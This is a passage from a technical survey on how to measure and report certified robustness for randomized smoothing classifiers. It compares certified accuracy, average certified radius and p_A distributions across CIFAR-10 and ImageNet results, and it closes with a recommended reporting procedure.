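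Certified accuracy is also easy to confuse with the certified ratio, which counts every certified prediction, right or wrong. For standard smoothing on ImageNet at radius 0.14, Zargarbashi and colleagues report a certified ratio of 70.1% and a certified accuracy of 56.1%. For the 14% of images that make up the difference, the certificate guarantees that a wrong label will not change within that radius.

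### The best noise level for each radius

Small noise levels suit small radii and large ones suit large radii, so a comparison at a single σ can penalize a method at radii for which nobody would use that σ. Sun and colleagues therefore suggest training each method at several noise levels and reporting, for each radius, the highest certified accuracy that any of them reaches. Applied to their CIFAR-10 results, with σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, this gives the following percentages:

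| Method | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 81.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 34.0 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| MACER | 78.7 | 68.3 | 55.9 | 42.1 | 34.0 | 23.8 | 18.6 | 13.8 |
| SmoothAdv | 73.4 | 65.6 | 57.0 | 47.5 | 33.7 | 24.0 | 18.4 | 13.4 |
| Consistency | 75.8 | 67.4 | 57.5 | 46.0 | 35.9 | 22.9 | 16.6 | 11.6 |
| SmoothMix | 77.1 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 45.0 | 37.6 | 26.4 | 18.6 | 13.6 |
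| CAT-RS | 76.3 | 68.1 | 58.8 | 48.2 | 38.5 | 27.1 | 19.3 | 14.2 |
| Method built to exploit ACR | 76.6 | 69.1 | 59.3 | 48.3 | 38.9 | 29.0 | 20.6 | 16.1 |

Gaussian training leads only at radius 0, where it is 4.7 points more accurate than the method built to exploit ACR. That method leads at every positive radius, including 1.25, 1.75 and 2.25, which the table omits, so the measure shows the trade-off only at radius 0. At σ = 1.0, Gaussian training also leads at radius 0.25, by 44.1% to 39.4%, but that lead disappears under this measure because both methods do much better at that radius with σ = 0.25.

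The same research group later used this method in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, where a second smoothed model chooses σ for each input. Sun and colleagues used the network trained this way at σ = 1.0 as their expert for large radii.

A row of this table does not describe any one classifier. It combines up to three networks, and a user who deploys one of them gets only that network's accuracies. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* gives an idea of the difference. On ImageNet, its authors compared Carlini and colleagues' diffusion denoiser at two fixed noise levels with a single system that chooses between those levels for each image:

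| Radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| σ chosen per image, classifier fine-tuned | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The single system covers the whole range of radii, but at every radius it scores 0.4 to 7.0 points below the better of the two fixed-level models, even though its classifier had extra fine-tuning.

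Trying more models also tends to raise the maximum, even if the added models are no better. If three equally good models had independent errors of about two points in their scores, the highest-scoring one would look almost two points better than it is. Testing them on the same images reduces this bias but does not remove it.

### The distribution of p_A

Computing this distribution requires running the classifier on many noisy copies of each test image, usually 100,000, and recording the share it labels correctly. The distribution is then plotted as the share of images whose p_A is at least p, for every p between 0 and 1. CERTIFY already produces these counts, so the only extra work is to save them. The confidence level α does not affect the distribution.

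All the other measures can be calculated from this curve. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* writes ACR as an integral over it,

ACR = ∫ R(p) h(p) dp, from p = 0.5 to 1,

where R(p) is the radius that a given N and α allow at p, and h is the density of p_A over the dataset. The paper notes that h depends on the model and the data and does not seem to follow any standard family of distributions, so it has to be measured.

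The curve can show problems that don't appear in certified accuracy at radius 0. *RRISE* compares several ways to estimate p_A on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25. An earlier method, which trains a network to predict p_A, certified 72.8% of images at radius 0, compared with 70.9% for ordinary sampling. But it estimated p_A between 0.5 and 0.75 for 67.6% of all images, compared with 17.0% for ordinary sampling. In that range, the certified radius is at most 0.17.

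#### Converting to another budget

Since the curve does not depend on a particular budget, it can predict certified accuracy for any smaller one without running the network again. Sun and colleagues work through the case of a small device that can afford only N = 100 noisy copies, with α = 0.01, at σ = 1 and radius 0.5:

1. A radius of 0.5 requires a lower bound of Φ(0.5), or 0.691, on p_A.
2. With 100 copies, the Clopper–Pearson bound reaches 0.691 only if at least 81 of them get the correct label. With 80 it falls just short.
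3. The image therefore needs a p_A of about 0.81.
4. On the curve for the method built to exploit ACR, 31.6% of images have a p_A of at least 0.81, so the expected certified accuracy is 31.6%.

With the usual 100,000 copies it is 36.5%. The 31.6% may be slightly low, since interpolating between the certified accuracies in the paper's main table gives about 32.6%. The same interpolation for the other three models in this case study shows how a smaller budget affects the comparison:

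| Model at σ = 1, radius 0.5 | N = 100,000, α = 0.001 | N = 100, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 36.5% | about 27% |
| Consistency | 37.8% | about 32% |
| CAT-RS | 37.2% | about 33% |
| Method built to exploit ACR | 36.5% | about 33% |

Gaussian training matches the method built to exploit ACR at the usual sampling budget but falls about six points behind at the small one, because more of its images have a p_A between 0.69 and 0.81. On ACR, the smaller budget shifts the comparison in the opposite direction, because it shortens the radii of very easy images the most.

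The conversion also works in reverse, so older results remain usable. At σ = 1 and the usual settings, a radius of 1.0 requires a p_A of about 0.845, so a published certified accuracy of 31.1% at that radius means that 31.1% of images have a p_A at least that high.

The result is only an expected value. An image with a p_A of 0.81 gets 81 or more correct labels in about half of all runs. Converting to a larger budget is less reliable, because 100,000 copies are too few to distinguish a p_A of 0.999999 from 1. Converting between noise levels is impossible, because changing σ changes p_A.

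#### Ranking models by the whole curve

Under Sun and colleagues' rule, one model is better than another only if its curve is higher at every p from 0.5 up. The better model's certified accuracy is then at least as high at every radius and for every budget, apart from sampling error. Its ACR is also higher, so the rule never reverses a ranking by ACR, though it leaves many pairs unranked.

The seven methods form 21 pairs at each noise level, or 63 in total. Sun and colleagues' examples and their table of certified accuracies together imply that only nine of these have an order:

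- At σ = 0.25, the method built to exploit ACR beats CAT-RS, and both beat Consistency and SmoothAdv.
- At σ = 0.5, CAT-RS beats SmoothMix.
- At σ = 1.0, CAT-RS beats SmoothMix and MACER, and the method built to exploit ACR also beats MACER.

Gaussian training neither beats nor loses to any other method. The method built to exploit ACR wins four comparisons and loses none, so this measure does not penalize it either. The rule excludes values of p below 0.5, where CERTIFY cannot certify the correct label, so a drop in p_A from 0.45 to 0.05 does not count against a model.

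The rule is also sensitive to sampling error. At σ = 1.0, SmoothAdv is ahead of SmoothMix at every listed radius up to 1.75, by as much as 1.3 points. But it trails by 0.2 points, or 20 images out of 10,000, at radii 2.0 and 2.5, so the rule leaves the pair unranked. A comparison that ignored differences smaller than the sampling error would rank more pairs.

### Sampling error, repeated training and classes

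All three measures are proportions of a test set, so their sampling error is easy to calculate. For a certified accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points on 10,000 images, 1.6 on 1,000, 2.2 on 500 and 5.0 on 100.

Comparisons are more precise when both models are tested on the same images, because the difference in certified accuracy then depends only on the images that exactly one model certifies. If there are m such images among n, the standard error of the difference is at most √m/n. This bound is 1.4 percentage points for 50 such images out of 500, and 0.3 for 1,000 out of 10,000. Readers can calculate it only if researchers publish the result for each image.

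Retraining the same network also changes the result. Across Sun and colleagues' three runs of their method, the standard deviation of certified accuracy was between 0.05 and 0.44 points. In the table of best accuracies above, the method led by 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 points at radii 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Averaged over the three runs, these leads shrink to 0.3, 0.1 and zero, so only its lead at larger radii is convincing. At radius 1.25 and above, the method still leads by at least 1.2 points.

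None of these measures shows how accuracy varies between classes. A classifier that certifies 60% of the images in every CIFAR-10 class has the same certified accuracy as one that certifies every image in six classes and none in the other four. Sun and colleagues' tables pool all classes, so they cannot show whether a method performs poorly on some of them.

Reporting certified accuracy by class would fill this gap, but it needs a large test set. The full CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images per class, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points for each class's accuracy. A subset of 500 images has about 50 per class, which raises the error to 7 points. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) certified 250 ImageNet images, each from a different class, and so left 750 of the 1,000 classes untested. Even with the full CIFAR-10 test set, the lowest of the ten class results will usually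 be somewhat below that class's true accuracy by chance.

### What papers reported in 2025 and 2026

Some papers still use ACR. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, report it alongside certified accuracy and claim a record of 2.886 on MNIST at σ = 1.0. In their own table of certified accuracies, however, SmoothMix certifies 99.0% of digits at radius 0.25, compared with 95.4% for their best version, and their method clearly leads only at radius 1.25 (92.0% against 88.3%).

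Other papers rely on certified accuracy. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* omits ACR from its main tables, and Lin and colleagues evaluate certified accuracy and certification time. *RRISE* reports certified accuracy and the distribution of radii, with averages and standard deviations over three seeds. However, its main comparison allows a 25% chance of error per certificate, while the usual limit is 0.1%.

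Some alternatives have worse problems than ACR. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026), which tests classifiers that base their predictions on human-named concepts, averages the radius only over correctly classified inputs. Suppose three inputs have radii of 0.2, 1.0 and 1.2, for an average of 0.8. If the classifier starts to mislabel the first, this average rises to 1.1, while ACR falls to 0.73. The paper also reports accuracy, which avoids the worst of this problem. Its results show that more noise can lower accuracy while increasing the average radius.

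*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports the median radius and certified accuracy at two preset radii, 0.05 and 0.15. It uses only 200 noisy copies per input, which caps the radius at about 1.8σ. On one dataset the median equals the cap at all three noise levels, so it reflects the number of copies rather than the model. On another, the median at σ = 1.0 is 0.139, although the model correctly certifies only 8% of inputs at radius 0.05. The median must therefore leave out wrong predictions or include their radii.

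Small differences in how certified accuracy is defined can also affect comparisons. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) counts only radii strictly above each threshold, while *RRISE* also counts radii equal to it. When many inputs reach the cap, certified accuracy at that radius can be high under the *RRISE* rule and zero under the stricter one. The *Geometry* paper also follows good practice by recertifying a released model on the full CIFAR-10 test set with a fixed random seed and code version.

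For audio classifiers, *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) found that a certified radius means little unless the paper reporting it states where the noise is added. Adding noise to a waveform gives a different guarantee from adding it to features computed from the waveform, and processing after the noise is added can change the scale of a perturbation by orders of magnitude.

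### The best certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

The methods from MACER to CAT-RS no longer represent the best that smoothing can do. Hedayatnia and colleagues start from Carlini and colleagues' combination of a diffusion denoiser and a classifier. The denoiser sometimes misjudges the noise and returns an image unlike those the classifier knows. They search for noise that causes especially harmful mistakes of this kind, and fine-tune the classifier on the results. The table compares their certified accuracies with those of ordinary fine-tuning and with the best older results from Sun and colleagues' tables:

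| Dataset | Radius | Gaussian training | Best method without a denoiser | Denoiser, ordinary fine-tuning | Denoiser, Hedayatnia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 66.7% | 69.1% | 69.6% | 69.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 50.0% | 59.3% | 57.0% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 34.0% | 48.3% | 48.8% | 54.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 23.8% | 38.9% | 42.8% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 49.4% | 55.8% | 68% | 74% |
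| ImageNet | 1.0 | 37.2% | 44.0% | 59% | 64% |
| ImageNet | 1.5 | 28.6% | 37.8% | 49% | 56% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 19.4% | 27.0% | 39% | 40% |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | 12.2% | 20.4% | 22% | 29% |

On ImageNet, the new results are 9 to 20 points above the best method without a denoiser. The denoiser has 552 million weights and the classifier another 87 million, so this is not a fair test of training losses. But it shows that a stronger base classifier can achieve more than any of the older losses did. On CIFAR-10, all four results come from models that are 75.2% accurate at radius 0, compared with 68.7% for Gaussian training at σ = 0.5.

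The lead over ordinary fine-tuning is less certain, because Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 500 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. On ImageNet, the gap between 74% and 68% is six images. If the new method had certified eight images that the other missed and lost two, an imbalance that large would arise by chance about 11% of the time. They also list higher figures for SmoothAdv on CIFAR-10, 74.9% at radius 0.25 and 63.4% at radius 0.5. These are well above SmoothAdv's results in Sun and colleagues' table and probably come from versions that used extra training data.

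Denoisers are slow because every noisy copy has to pass through a large diffusion model. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) found that a method that denoises in many steps took 52 minutes on one ImageNet image. They instead trained a single network to give similar internal representations to an image at neighboring noise levels, then fine-tuned it to classify. On ImageNet, this network improved certified accuracy over Carlini and colleagues' method by 5.3% on average and by up to 11.6% at larger radii, with about one eighty-fifth of the computation.

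Lin and colleagues list much higher certified accuracies for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, but these are hard to compare with other results. Their own method scores 81.1% at radius 0.5 and 75.2% at radius 1.0 with a network trained without noise. When they tested a network trained this way by sampling noisy copies of each image, it was right on only 8.4% of images at radius 0, while their method gives 85.4%. Their analytic approximation must therefore greatly overestimate p_A on most images. It treats the network as linear around each image, which is reasonable only for small noise. They also list 78.4% and 74.0% for UCAN, a 2025 method that uses asymmetric noise. With this noise, the certified region extends farther in some directions than in others, so UCAN's radii may not be comparable with ordinary L2 radii.

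### A reporting procedure

1. Before training, state what an attacker can change, where the noise enters, the scale of the inputs, and one or two radii that matter for the application.
2. Choose σ and all other settings on validation images. Give every method, including Gaussian training, the same number of noisy copies and a similar amount of tuning.
3. Certify the full test set if possible, or else a published list of images that covers all classes. State N, α, the formula for the radius, and whether a radius equal to the threshold counts.
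4. Report certified accuracy at the chosen radii, with the same model's accuracy at radius 0 beside it. Add the full curve for each σ, and label any best-over-σ results as a combination of several models.
5. Publish the number of correct labels among the noisy copies of each image, so that others can compute the p_A distribution, convert it to another budget and compare models image by image.
6. Train with at least three random seeds and give the standard deviation along with the sampling error.
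7. Report certified accuracy for each class, or at least for the worst ones.
8. Give the time per certified image and the size of every network involved, including any denoiser.
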